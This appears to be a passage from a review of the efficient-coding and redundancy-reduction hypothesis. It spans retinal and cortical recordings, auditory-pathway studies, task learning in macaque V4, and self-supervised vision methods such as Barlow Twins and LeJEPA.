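Measuring the redundancy of a whole population is still difficult. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, avoid counting every possible response pattern by assuming that neurons vary independently once the stimulus is known. This assumption predicted the correlations between neurons well in the visual cortex of mice viewing striped patterns. It failed for 53 salamander retinal neurons responding to a moving bar, where the correlations were much stronger. Some of these correlations could come from details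 of the bar's movement that were lost when Li and colleagues reduced the stimulus to 32 positions.

### Thresholds decorrelate more than surrounds do

Atick and Redlich's theory attributes decorrelation in bright light to the surrounds of receptive fields. In 2012, researchers tested this by showing isolated salamander retinas a flickering pattern with correlations like those of natural scenes. Retinal processing removed 92 per cent of the correlation between cells with receptive fields 300 micrometres apart. With white noise, nearby ganglion cells were more correlated than the stimulus, since their receptive fields overlap. The retina therefore reduces correlation only for the kind of input it should suit under the theory, much as the thalamus does for correlations over time.

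But surrounds accounted for only about 25 per cent of the reduction. About 60 per cent came from nonlinear processing, especially the high threshold that the signal must pass before a cell fires, and about 15 per cent came from noise. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) also compared correlations between ganglion cells with those in the stimulus, and its results were consistent with these findings.

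A threshold reduces correlation because two signals that vary together do not always cross it together. The effect is easy to calculate for Gaussian signals and cells that either fire or stay silent:

| Correlation before the threshold | Cells fire half the time | Cells fire a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.10 |

A high threshold weakens negative correlations most, since two opposite signals are rarely both high. This could explain why the measured correlations between ON and OFF cells were so close to zero.

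Decorrelation by noise does not make the code more efficient, and a threshold discards information about everything below it. A high threshold can still help when impulses are scarce and unreliable. Suppose a cell can average only 0.3 impulses per time window, and the number in each window varies randomly around its expected value. If the cell signals an event that happens in half the windows, it can use an average of 0.6 impulses each time, but it will often fire none and miss the event. This code carries 0.27 bits per window. If the event happens in a tenth of the windows, the cell can average 3 impulses each time and carry 0.42 bits. If the event happens in a hundredth of the windows, the cell can average 30 impulses each time, but it carries only 0.08 bits because the event is so rare.

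In a more realistic version of this calculation, the researchers found that the thresholds of salamander and macaque ganglion cells were close to optimal for their average firing rates. Their results therefore count against the standard explanation of the surround more than against efficient coding. They also complicate Dan and colleagues' conclusion that linear filtering explains most of the whitening in the thalamus. Dan and colleagues included a threshold in their predictions too, but did not measure how much of the whitening it caused.

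Nonlinear processing can also make cells' responses more alike. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) showed marmoset and mouse retinas natural images that moved as they would when the animal shifts its gaze. These shifts could make ganglion cells fire together, even cells of different types. Many ganglion cells apply a threshold to the signal from each small part of their receptive field before adding the signals up. When a detailed texture moves across the receptive field, some parts become brighter and others darker. The increases excite the cell while the threshold blocks the decreases, so the cell fires even if the average brightness has not changed. Neighbouring cells can therefore all respond to the same texture.

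### Eighty per cent of the optimum

Redundancy between cells does not by itself show that a code is inefficient. In *Efficient coding of spatial information in the primate retina*, Doi, Gauthier and colleagues (2012) compared the retina's measured connections with optimal ones, which studies of overlap do not do. They measured how individual cones connect to the four main types of ganglion cell in the primate retina, then calculated the most informative set of connections for natural images, given the same number of ganglion cells, total response variance and total connection strength.

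The real retina transmitted about 80 per cent as much spatial information as the calculated optimum, and ganglion cells of the same type were about 30 per cent redundant in both. This result is much harder to dismiss than a general resemblance between receptive fields, because it measures how far the retina falls short of the optimum.

The result from Doi and colleagues does not completely answer Puchalla and colleagues, who studied another species and measured redundancy differently. Doi and colleagues used a linear model of how ganglion cells encode spatial detail, but the most redundant responses to gaze shifts came from nonlinear processing. They also fixed the number of cells and the total strength of the connections in advance, so their calculation does not explain why the retina has those particular resources.

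### Forty cell types and ten bits per second

Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, accepts that efficient coding explains some broad features of the retina, such as receptive-field surrounds, the preference for changing light and the split between ON and OFF cells. But he objects that redundancy reduction requires only two types of ganglion cell, one ON and one OFF, while the retina has about 40. Each type covers the visual field with its own grid of cells, so the brain receives about 40 differently processed versions of the image.

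He also argues that vision discards most of the information it receives. He estimates that the cones can transmit about $10^9$ bits per second, while perception extracts only about 10. He therefore thinks the retina probably starts discarding what the animal will not use, and suggests thinking of retinal processing as "selective computation with loss of information". Barlow's passwords were an early version of this idea.

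The exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Atick cited older studies of reading and visual perception that gave 40 to 50 bits per second, and a 1951 estimate that photoreceptors collect more than 5 million bits per second, which would make the reduction about a hundred-thousandfold. Despite this uncertainty, the reduction is far too large for redundancy reduction to explain. If natural images are 90 per cent redundant, removing all of the redundancy would shorten the message only tenfold.

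However, most of the discarding could happen in the brain rather than the retina. With 100 time slots and 5 impulses per second, Barlow's formula gives each optic nerve fibre a capacity of 29 bits per second, or about 29 million for a nerve of a million fibres. Noise would lower this, but the nerve could still carry far more than 10 bits per second. By this rough calculation, capacity falls about 35-fold between the cones and the optic nerve, and the rate then falls by a factor of up to about 3 million between the nerve and perception. The brain might also use different parts of the message at different moments.

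The number of cell types is better evidence against the hypothesis, because it concerns the retina itself. Meister suggests that each type may compute something needed for a particular behaviour. One type in the mouse responds to slow movement of the whole image and sends its signals to nuclei that help keep the eyes steady. But he concedes that cell types do not always match behaviours so closely. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, yet the ganglion cells that respond to such shapes also respond to objects that merely flash, so the brain must combine signals from several types of cell to recognise the threat.

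### Deriving more than two types

Theorists have replied that Meister's figure of two types comes from models that are too simple. Ocko and colleagues (2018) calculated how two kinds of cell should share a limited number of impulses when encoding natural films instead of still images. In such films, fine detail and rapid change both have little power, so a cell sensitive to both at once would mostly transmit noise. The best solution was many small, slow cells and fewer large, fast ones. These resemble the primate retina's midget and parasol cells, and the calculation also predicted how their proportions change with distance from the centre of gaze. When the model's cells had a threshold, each kind split into ON and OFF cells, giving four types.

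Those four types make up about 70 per cent of primate ganglion cells. But Virgili and Marre cite a count of 23 to 32 types in the macaque, so the theory explains most of the cells but leaves about 20 to 30 types unexplained, each averaging only 1 or 2 per cent of the cells. This weakens Meister's objection if we want to explain how the optic nerve uses most of its fibres, but not if we want to explain why the retina has so many types of cell.

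Efficient coding has explained some further specialisation, such as the division between cells that respond briefly to a change and cells that keep responding. Virgili and Marre think it fails to explain the rest partly because most theories still model cells as nearly linear. Two cell types can respond almost identically to simple stimuli but very differently to natural ones, so a model without the relevant nonlinear processing would not predict that they are separate types.

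Their other explanation is that primates use midget and parasol cells for many purposes, so these cells may do best to send as much general information as possible. Efficient coding could then predict them well even if evolution never favoured information for its own sake. A cell that serves only two or three behaviours should instead preserve the information those behaviours need, including information about rare events such as a predator approaching. Assigning each cell type a single job would not work either, because one type in the mouse helps to detect approaching threats and also responds when an image recurs after an eye movement.

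On this view, what counts as noise depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues (2021) calculated the best way for a fly to detect movement of the whole scene, treating every other change in the light, including shadows and local movement, as noise. The best detector was very different from one designed only for random variation in neurons. A retina in daylight might therefore need a code suited to high noise, even when its cells respond reliably.

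## Recordings from the cortex

Barlow abandoned the idea that the cortex compresses its input because V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres. The cortex could still use fewer impulses or make its neurons more independent, and early recordings with natural scenes supported both ideas. William Vinje and Jack Gallant (2000) recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing films that imitated what a neuron's receptive field would pass over as the monkey looked around a scene. They first showed only the part of the scene inside the receptive field, then widened the window to as much as four times the field's diameter.

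To see whether this made the code sparser, they needed a measure of how selective each neuron was. Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovée had used one in 1995 on the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. It divides the square of a neuron's average response by the average of its squared responses:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to image $i$, and $n$ is the number of images. With ten images, the ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them and 0.1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Vinje and Gallant used a rescaled version of this ratio.

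When the monkeys saw more of the scene, individual neurons became more selective, fewer neurons were strongly active at once, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. The surroundings strengthened some responses and weakened others rather than suppressing them all. The responses of oriented linear filters to natural images still depend heavily on one another, and this result suggests that real neurons remove some of that dependence by taking the surroundings into account.

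Cortical activity is not sparse enough to achieve compression, though. Ramos and colleagues cite average cortical firing rates below one impulse per second, but V1 neurons would have to fire only about once every five minutes to reduce V1's capacity to that of the optic nerves.

There is also good evidence that V1 uses fewer impulses for common stimuli, as Barlow predicted in 1961. In *A power law describes the magnitude of adaptation in neural populations*, Tring, Dipoppa and Ringach (2023) showed mice the same stimuli in environments that differed in how often each stimulus appeared. The ratio of the sizes of the response to a stimulus in two environments was a power of the ratio of its probabilities. If the exponent were $-0.25$, for example, a stimulus that became 16 times as common would produce a response half as large. The pattern of activity across neurons hardly changed, so other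 cells could still identify the stimulus without information about how the code had adapted.

### Redundancy along the auditory pathway

Barlow's original hypothesis concerns how a relay's output compares with its input, so the most direct test is to measure redundancy at successive stages. Chechik, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Reduction of information redundancy in the ascending auditory pathway*, measured it in cats, in the inferior colliculus of the midbrain, the auditory thalamus and the primary auditory cortex. They played natural sounds and calculated how much the neurons' responses revealed about which sound was playing. Midbrain neurons were substantially more redundant than neurons in the thalamus or cortex, largely because of their frequency tuning.

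This is some of the best support for redundancy reduction beyond the first relays, but redundancy can also fall because neurons become noisier. If the two fibres that signal the same flash are each wrong 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, their overlap drops from 60 to 16 per cent of the information one fibre carries, without any recoding. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the results in cats, because Chechik and colleagues found that single neurons in the thalamus and cortex carried only somewhat less information than those in the midbrain, and lower firing rates accounted for most of the difference.

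The pathway may also discard information, which Barlow distinguished from reducing redundancy. *Subcortical origin of nonlinear sound encoding in auditory cortex* reports that activity in the cortex was a poor predictor of activity in the midbrain and thalamus, and that predictions got worse with more stages between the cortex and the area being predicted. This suggests that the processing is irreversible, although the missing information could also be in cortical neurons that nobody recorded.

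Buck, Dupont and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes*, made a similar comparison using 3,094 neurons from ten awake mice and a simulated auditory nerve. The mice heard two tones that glided randomly up and down. For each moment, the researchers found the 100 moments with the most similar responses, averaged the corresponding sounds, and checked how well this average matched the actual sound. Redundancy between the firing rates of two neurons fell from the nerve to the thalamus and cortex, but much less than in the cats. Redundancy in the timing of impulses showed no clear trend.

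Buck and colleagues point out that, from the midbrain to the cortex, the number of neurons increases more than the redundancy between pairs falls. Total redundancy therefore probably rises, as Barlow argued for vision. The thalamus complicates this argument because it has only about a third as many neurons as the central part of the inferior colliculus and an eighth as many as the auditory cortex.

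### How thousands of neurons share the variance

Recording pairs of neurons reveals little about how activity is organised across a large population. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 while showing the animals 2,800 natural images twice each. They split the population's activity into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of neurons, ordered by how much they vary. For two correlated receptors, the components are the sum and the difference of their responses. To exclude noise, they counted only variation that repeated across the two showings.

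In a fully decorrelated code whose neurons all vary equally, every component has the same variance. In the mice's V1, the variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$. With 1,000 components, the first ten would hold 39 per cent of the variance, compared with 1 per cent in the decorrelated code. The pattern persisted when the researchers whitened the images, so it did not simply come from the correlations in natural scenes.

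Stringer and colleagues argued that a fully decorrelated code would be too sensitive to small changes in the image. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a simple case that shows why. Suppose that neurons encode a direction $\theta$ with pairs of responses

$$n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta \quad\text{and}\quad n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

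The variance of the $n$th pair falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the decorrelated code. With 1,000 pairs and $\alpha = 0$, changing the direction by one degree alters the population's response about as much as switching to a random direction. With $\alpha = 4$, the squared change in the response is about 0.02 per cent of the squared change for a random direction.

For a very small change $\delta$, the squared change in the response is $\delta^2\sum n^{2-\alpha}$. As more pairs are added, this sum stays finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3. If the stimulus varies in $D$ ways instead of one, the number of patterns up to frequency $k$ grows as $k^D$, so the $n$th pattern has a frequency of about $n^{1/D}$. The sum becomes $\sum n^{2/D-\alpha}$, which is finite only if

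$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{D}$$

Natural images vary in so many ways that this limit is close to 1, the exponent found in the mice. The theory requires a steeper fall for simpler stimuli, with an exponent of at least 1.5 for those that vary in four ways. Stringer and colleagues confirmed that simpler stimuli produced a steeper fall. They concluded that V1 spreads its variance about as evenly as it can while still responding similarly to similar images.

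Tatsukawa and Teramae accept the limit but dispute the reason for it. They measured the code by its Fisher information, which sets how precisely anyone could estimate a stimulus from the responses: an unbiased estimate cannot have a variance smaller than 1 divided by the Fisher information. If the stimulus itself contains noise of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and each neuron adds noise of variance $\sigma_0^2$, the Fisher information about $\theta$ is

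$$I = \frac{S}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 S}, \qquad S = \sum_n n^{2-\alpha}$$

When the code becomes extremely sensitive, $S$ grows without limit and $I$ approaches $1/\sigma_1^2$, which is all the information the noisy stimulus contains. So sensitivity does not destroy information, because the components that change slowly with the stimulus remain intact and a decoder can rely on them.

Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that energy sets the limit instead. With very many neurons and equal noise from both sources, the code has 62 per cent of the maximum information at $\alpha = 4$ and all of it at 3 or below. But the total activity, $\sum n^{-\alpha}$, rises as the exponent falls, from 1.20 at $\alpha = 3$ to 1.64 at 2, and grows without limit at 1. An exponent of 3 therefore gives all the information for the least energy. This makes the power law an example of efficient coding, although the calculation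 assumes a decoder that uses the whole population optimally.

The power law is also in doubt. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that two exponents describe mouse V1 better than one, because the variance of later components falls faster than Stringer and colleagues had found. If so, V1 is further from a decorrelated code than Stringer and colleagues thought, and neither explanation needs to account for an exponent of exactly 1. For macaques, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1, but from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of components in humans.

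By either measurement, V1 does not fully decorrelate its responses to natural images. This refutes the simplest version of the hypothesis, but theories that include noise never predicted full decorrelation, because in them an efficient code suppresses components too unreliable to be worth sending.

### Two monkeys learn to judge orientation

None of these recordings followed an animal as it learned. If the cortex adapts its code to new regularities, practising a task should make the neurons involved less redundant. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, by Liu, Pletenev, Haefner and Snyder, tests this in V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1.

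Two monkeys each learned to tell horizontal from vertical in one task and to tell the two diagonals apart in another. Each stimulus was a patch of flickering visual noise in which one orientation was stronger than the others. After 1.6 seconds, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. As the monkeys improved, the researchers made the task harder by weakening the orientation signal. They recorded over weeks, and the main analysis included 14 to 48 sessions per task. Each monkey had practised one of its tasks before surgeons implanted the electrodes, so those two sets of recordings do not cover the start of learning.

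The electrodes picked up an average of 34 units in one monkey and 83 in the other, where a unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrodes could not separate. The number varied from day to day, so within each task Liu and colleagues compared samples of equal size, between 17 and 55 units.

They measured redundancy as a difference in Fisher information:

$$I_{\text{redundancy}} = I_{\text{shuffle}} - I_{\text{real}}$$

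$I_{\text{real}}$ is the information about orientation in the responses as recorded. $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the information after shuffling each neuron's responses to the same stimulus between trials. Shuffling preserves each neuron's average response and variability, but the neurons no longer fluctuate together. Because the shuffled neurons vary independently, $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the sum of the information they carry individually.

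Suppose that each of two neurons changes its average response by 1 when the stimulus changes by one unit, and that each has noise of variance 1. Alone, each has a Fisher information of 1. What they have together depends on how their noise is correlated and on whether they prefer the same orientation:

| Preferred orientation | Noise correlation | $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ | $I_{\text{real}}$ | $I_{\text{redundancy}}$ |
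|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Same | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Opposite | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The same noise correlation can reduce or increase the information two neurons carry, depending on which orientations they prefer. When both prefer the same orientation, noise that raises both responses looks like a change in the stimulus, and averaging the responses removes little of it. When they prefer opposite orientations, subtracting one response from the other cancels much of the noise but keeps the signal.

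At the start of training, redundancy was close to zero in all four cases (two monkeys, each trained on two tasks). It then rose until about half of the average neuron's information was redundant. Liu and colleagues compared this rise with a learning index, which combines how closely the monkey's strategy matched the ideal one with how strongly the stimulus determined its choices. Redundancy correlated with the index at 0.74, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.65 in the four cases. The relationship was stronger among the neurons most informative about the task, and eye movements did not explain it.

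The average noise correlation fell in one case, rose in another and stayed about the same in the other two. Redundancy can change even when this average does not, because it depends on which neurons fluctuate together, and small correlations add up in a large group. If 55 neurons like those in the example all preferred the same orientation, a noise correlation of 0.019 would make half of their information redundant.

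At the end of most sessions, the monkeys also viewed similar stimuli without having to judge orientation. Redundancy during passive viewing was unrelated to learning in three of the four cases, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.06, but the correlation was 0.74 in the fourth. In the same three cases, redundancy late in training was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing. Both sets of recordings came from the same neurons on the same day, so permanent changes in the pathway from the eye are unlikely to be the main cause.

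### Fisher redundancy is not Barlow's redundancy

Unlike Shannon redundancy, the measure that rose in V4 concerns only the distinction between two orientations and counts only the overlap that comes from shared noise. The two fibres that signal the same flash have independent errors, so they have no redundancy by this measure, even if their Shannon redundancy is high.

In a much larger example, Li and colleagues analysed 8,991 neurons in mouse V1. They assumed that the neurons vary independently, which sets Fisher redundancy to zero. Even so, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 striped patterns the mouse was seeing, and 613 provided within 1 per cent of the maximum of 5 bits. The other 8,000 or so could add almost no information about which pattern it was, although they may be needed for finer distinctions.

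The V4 result cannot refute Barlow's claim that a relay's output is less redundant than its input across everything an animal normally senses. Liu and colleagues recorded only from V4 and did not measure its input. The neurons could also be nearly independent during ordinary vision and still share information in a task where every part of the stimulus has the same orientation for 1.6 seconds.

The result counts against extending Barlow's idea to learning. He predicted in 1961 that recoding would change when the probabilities of stimuli changed, and weeks of practice gave the monkeys a new regularity that an efficient code could have removed. Instead, the neurons came to share more information. But redundancy started near zero, so a rise would have been much easier to detect than a fall.

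Small samples may also miss redundancy that limits a whole population. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies that found such redundancy without a task recorded at least ten times as many neurons. However, *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* reports that in recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in mouse V1 during passive viewing, information about small differences in orientation kept growing with the number of neurons. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much of this redundancy the cortex has before learning.

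### Efficient recoding or shared beliefs

Liu and colleagues tested two competing accounts of what sensory neurons do. In the efficient feedforward account, each stage turns the signal from the eye into a form that the next stage can use more easily. Learning and attention improve the code by removing overlap and suppressing shared noise, so they should reduce redundancy.

In the other account, perception is probabilistic inference, and a neuron's activity represents a belief about some feature, such as an edge at a particular place. The belief combines input from the eye with prior expectations from the rest of the brain. A decision area gathers evidence from many neurons, estimates the orientation and sends that estimate back to the same neurons. Each neuron then carries some of the evidence the others received, so redundancy should rise.

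Suppose two neurons each receive a separate measurement of the stimulus, with independent noise of variance 1. Each has a Fisher information of 1, and together they have 2. If feedback lets each neuron respond to the average of both measurements, each has a Fisher information of 2, but together they still have only 2 because their responses are now identical. $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ has risen from 2 to 4 while $I_{\text{real}}$ has stayed at 2, so half the information is redundant even though none has been lost.

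The recordings broadly fit this pattern. The information in individual neurons rose with learning in all four cases, and the real information in the recorded group rose in three. If the monkeys' neurons had merely gained shared noise, the real information should have fallen. Under the inference account, it can rise in a small sample because the recorded neurons also receive evidence from unrecorded ones. Rainer, Lee and Logothetis (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on the Function of Monkey Extrastriate Visual Cortex*, had likewise found that V4 neurons carried more information after monkeys learned to identify degraded pictures, and traced the gain to stronger neural activity.

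Stronger activity could explain the rise in redundancy more simply. Suppose the signal reaching V4 already contains a little noise that all the neurons share, and each neuron adds noise of its own. If attention triples the neurons' sensitivity to the signal, it also triples their response to the shared noise. For 50 similar neurons, if the shared noise initially has a thousandth of the variance of each neuron's own noise, the redundant fraction rises from 5 to 30 per cent. This increase might occur only while the monkey was paying attention, which would also fit the results from passive viewing.

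Changes within each trial make that explanation less convincing. If neurons keep passing on information from earlier frames, redundancy should grow while the stimulus is on the screen. After training, it grew over the 1.6 seconds in three cases and within the first 450 milliseconds in the fourth. The real information rose less than the inference model predicted, or fell, whereas increasing sensitivity should have raised it.

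The direction of the change in redundancy therefore favours inference over the efficient feedforward account, but it does not show where the shared information comes from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that connections within V4, as well as feedback from decision areas, could spread it. If feedback does, silencing it in a trained monkey should make individual neurons less informative about the task and reduce redundancy. Recording from a much larger share of V4 would also test the inference account against the feedforward one. Sharing information cannot create it, so the inference account predicts that the total information about the task will not rise with learning, while the feedforward account predicts that it will.

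### Why redundancy can be useful

Sharing information is worthwhile if the neurons that use it each have only a few inputs. Suppose that 100 neurons each receive one measurement with noise of variance 1, and that each adds noise of variance 0.1 when it sends its response. The table compares the Fisher information available to a cell that reads some or all of them:

| Neurons read | Each sends its own measurement | All send the shared average |
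|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 44 |
| 32 | 29 | 76 |
| 100 | 91 | 91 |

When the neurons share information, a cell that receives input from only eight of the 100 gets six times as much information as it would without sharing, because each neuron already carries evidence from the whole group and combining several averages out the noise they add. The cell would also lose little if a few of its inputs failed. Sharing gives no benefit to a cell that receives input from all 100.

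Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in a model of 256 neurons that learned the orientation task. As the model learned, the total information in the 256 neurons fell, but the information available to a cell that read only a small subset of them rose. The increase was larger for smaller subsets.

Shared information may also explain why single neurons often seem to carry almost as much information about a task as the whole animal has. An animal that combined thousands of independent neurons should do far better than any one of them, but combining them adds much less if most of a neuron's information comes from the others. Liu and colleagues mention other possible benefits of sharing, including faster learning and impulses that reach the next cell together and so have a stronger effect. Sharing also has a drawback, because a mistaken belief sent back to the sensory neurons would bias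 all of them in the same direction, and combining more of them would not correct it.

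## Artificial networks trained to reduce redundancy

Nobody knows what objective, if any, shaped the cortex, so recordings that show redundancy rising or falling usually fit more than one theory. Researchers choose an artificial network's objective, and they can remove part of it to see what changes. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method, named after Horace Barlow, whose objective includes redundancy reduction. The method is self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from unlabelled images.

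### Two altered copies of every photograph

Training starts with a batch of 2,048 photographs. A program makes two altered copies of each by cropping it at random and resizing the crop. It may also flip a copy left to right, change its colours, turn it grey, blur it or invert its bright tones. The same network then turns every copy into a code of 8,192 numbers, one for each output unit.

Next, the program compares the two sets of codes. For each unit, it subtracts the average over the batch and divides by the spread. It then calculates the correlation $C_{ij}$ between unit $i$'s responses to the first copies and unit $j$'s responses to the second copies. These correlations form a square matrix, and the network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce

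$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum, the agreement term, is zero when every unit responds in the same way to both copies of a photograph. The second, the redundancy term, is weighted by $\lambda$ and is zero when different units are uncorrelated. If both terms are zero, $C$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose that there are only two units and that

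$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agreement term is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and the redundancy term is $\lambda \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5\lambda$. Zbontar and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 0.005$, which makes the redundancy term only 0.0025 here. But 8,192 units have about 67 million off-diagonal correlations, so off-diagonal correlations of just 0.016 add about as much to the loss as diagonal ones of 0.9.

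After training Barlow Twins for 1,000 passes through the ImageNet photographs, Zbontar and colleagues discarded the last three layers and froze the rest of the network. They used labelled images to train a simple linear classifier on the 2,048 remaining outputs. The classifier named the main object correctly in 73.2 per cent of test images, compared with 75.3 per cent for the best rival self-supervised method and 76.5 per cent for a network of the same type trained entirely with labels. When only 1 per cent of the images had labels, Barlow Twins reached 55.0 per cent, slightly better than its rivals. These results were competitive in 2021.

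Accuracy kept improving as Zbontar and colleagues widened the code, whereas the accuracy of two rival methods soon levelled off. Surprisingly, the improvement continued even when the code was wider than the 2,048-unit layer that feeds it. A nonlinear network can have more uncorrelated outputs than inputs, as the signals $x$, $y$ and $xy$ showed, but 8,192 uncorrelated units may still depend heavily on one another.

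Some of the benefit of wider codes may have come from a heavier penalty on redundancy. Zbontar and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed as they added units, so the growing number of off-diagonal correlations gave redundancy more weight in the loss. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tried codes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 units in small networks, with three values of $\lambda$ for each. They chose 256 units and a $\lambda$ of 0.163. The product of these two numbers is about 42, almost the same as in the original method.

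### What each term contributes

Zbontar and colleagues removed each term in turn, using a shorter training run of 300 passes:

| Objective | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 71.4% |
| Agreement only | 57.3% |
| Redundancy only | 0.1% |

With the redundancy-reduction term alone, accuracy is exactly at chance, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The term requires units to be uncorrelated, but they need not represent anything in the photograph. Units that responded only to the random alterations would satisfy it perfectly, because the codes of the two copies would then be unrelated.

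The agreement term has the opposite weakness. If every photograph got the same code, the two copies would always agree but the code would be useless, a failure called collapse. The redundancy term helps to prevent this, as does dividing each unit's responses by their spread, since a unit that never varies has no spread to divide by. But division cannot prevent a partial collapse in which all the units vary together. In the two-unit example, every entry of $C$ would then be 1, making the agreement term zero and the redundancy term $2\lambda$. Partial collapse may be why accuracy with the agreement term alone fell to 57.3 per cent instead of to chance. When Zbontar and colleagues kept both terms but removed the division and a similar step in earlier layers, accuracy fell to 53.4 per cent. Removing only the step in earlier layers made little difference.

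The agreement term also makes the network discard information. If the alterations include flipping, a photograph and its mirror image should get the same code, which loses the one bit that distinguishes them. Altering colours likewise makes the network discard some colour information. In Barlow's terms, the method is partly selective coding, and only the redundancy term resembles what he proposed in 1961.

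Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, derive both terms from the mutual information between the codes of the two copies, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. They start from a known lower bound, in which $T$ is any score for a pair of codes:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) \geq \langle T \rangle_{\text{same photograph}} - \log \langle e^{T} \rangle_{\text{unrelated photographs}}$$

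The first part rewards high scores for copies of the same photograph and leads to the agreement term. The second penalises high scores for unrelated photographs and, after several approximations, leads to the redundancy term. An example with two standardised units shows why. If $T$ is the sum of the products of matching units, its variance over unrelated photographs is 2 when the two units are uncorrelated and 2.5 when their correlation is 0.5. The extra 0.5 is the sum of squared correlations from the example above.

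This derivation explains why the two terms are used together. But the network maximises the information that the alterations preserve, which can be much less than the photograph contains.

The choice of alterations therefore largely determines what the network learns, and Zbontar and colleagues found that removing some of them reduced accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) notes that most natural images keep their meaning when flipped left to right, whereas flipping them upside down can put the sky at the bottom. The survey also describes a method that learns by predicting an image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Its code has to keep information about orientation that a network trained to ignore rotation would discard.

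### Redundancy beyond pairs

Barlow Twins penalises correlations between pairs of units, so it can miss dependence that involves many units. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one unit is the scaled sum of all the others, which are independent of each other. If there are 100 others, the unit's correlation with each is 0.1, but together they determine it completely.

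They therefore measured redundancy by how well a predictor can work out one unit's activity from the rest. A linear predictor would detect the dependence in their example but not the one between $x$, $y$ and $xy$, which requires a nonlinear predictor. They also turned this measure into a training method. At each step, they hide about half the units and have a predictor guess the hidden values from the visible ones. The main network still has to make the two copies agree, but it also learns to make the predictor fail. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in three collections:

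| Redundancy penalised | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 34.1 | 50.8 |
| Correlations between pairs (Barlow Twins) | 92.2 | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| Linear dependence on many units | 92.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Nonlinear dependence on many units | 86.7 | 47.7 | 64.3 |

Penalising linear dependence on many units worked about as well as Barlow Twins, and penalising nonlinear dependence worked much worse. But the nonlinear predictor also left more redundancy in the codes, so this result does not show that removing nonlinear dependence is harmful. Training the two networks against each other may have been harder when the predictor was nonlinear. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude only that they have no evidence of a benefit from penalising nonlinear dependence.

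They also compared accuracy with the redundancy that remained after training. In Barlow Twins and their own linear method, networks with less linear redundancy were more accurate. Across different self-supervised methods, this relationship appeared on ImageNet-100 but not on the two CIFAR collections. The four methods that beat theirs on at least one collection all had less redundancy. The researchers take this as evidence that good methods reduce redundancy even without a training term for it, but two of the four, Barlow Twins and VICReg, have such a term.

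### Successors in 2025 and 2026

A more recent method, *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), trains units to be fully independent instead of only uncorrelated. It keeps an agreement term but pushes the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a factorial code in which every unit follows the same bell curve and is independent of the others. Balestriero and LeCun proved that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks when those tasks are not known in advance. They tested the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

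To check the distribution, LeJEPA projects a batch of codes onto many random directions and compares each set of projections with a bell curve. Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this check is weak. They took batches of 256 codes with 64 units each, confined them to fewer dimensions, and adjusted them to score as well as possible. Codes that used only 48 of the 64 dimensions always passed, and codes that used 32 passed 90 per cent of the time.

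Checking more directions does not help, because the batch is too small. A code confined to 48 dimensions has more variance in some directions than in others. By Das and Chaudhari's formula, these directional variances themselves have a variance of about 0.010, hardly more than the 0.008 that chance produces in a batch of 256. In a batch of 1,024, chance produces only 0.002, and the check detects that the code is confined. A low redundancy penalty during training therefore does not guarantee that the code has little redundancy.

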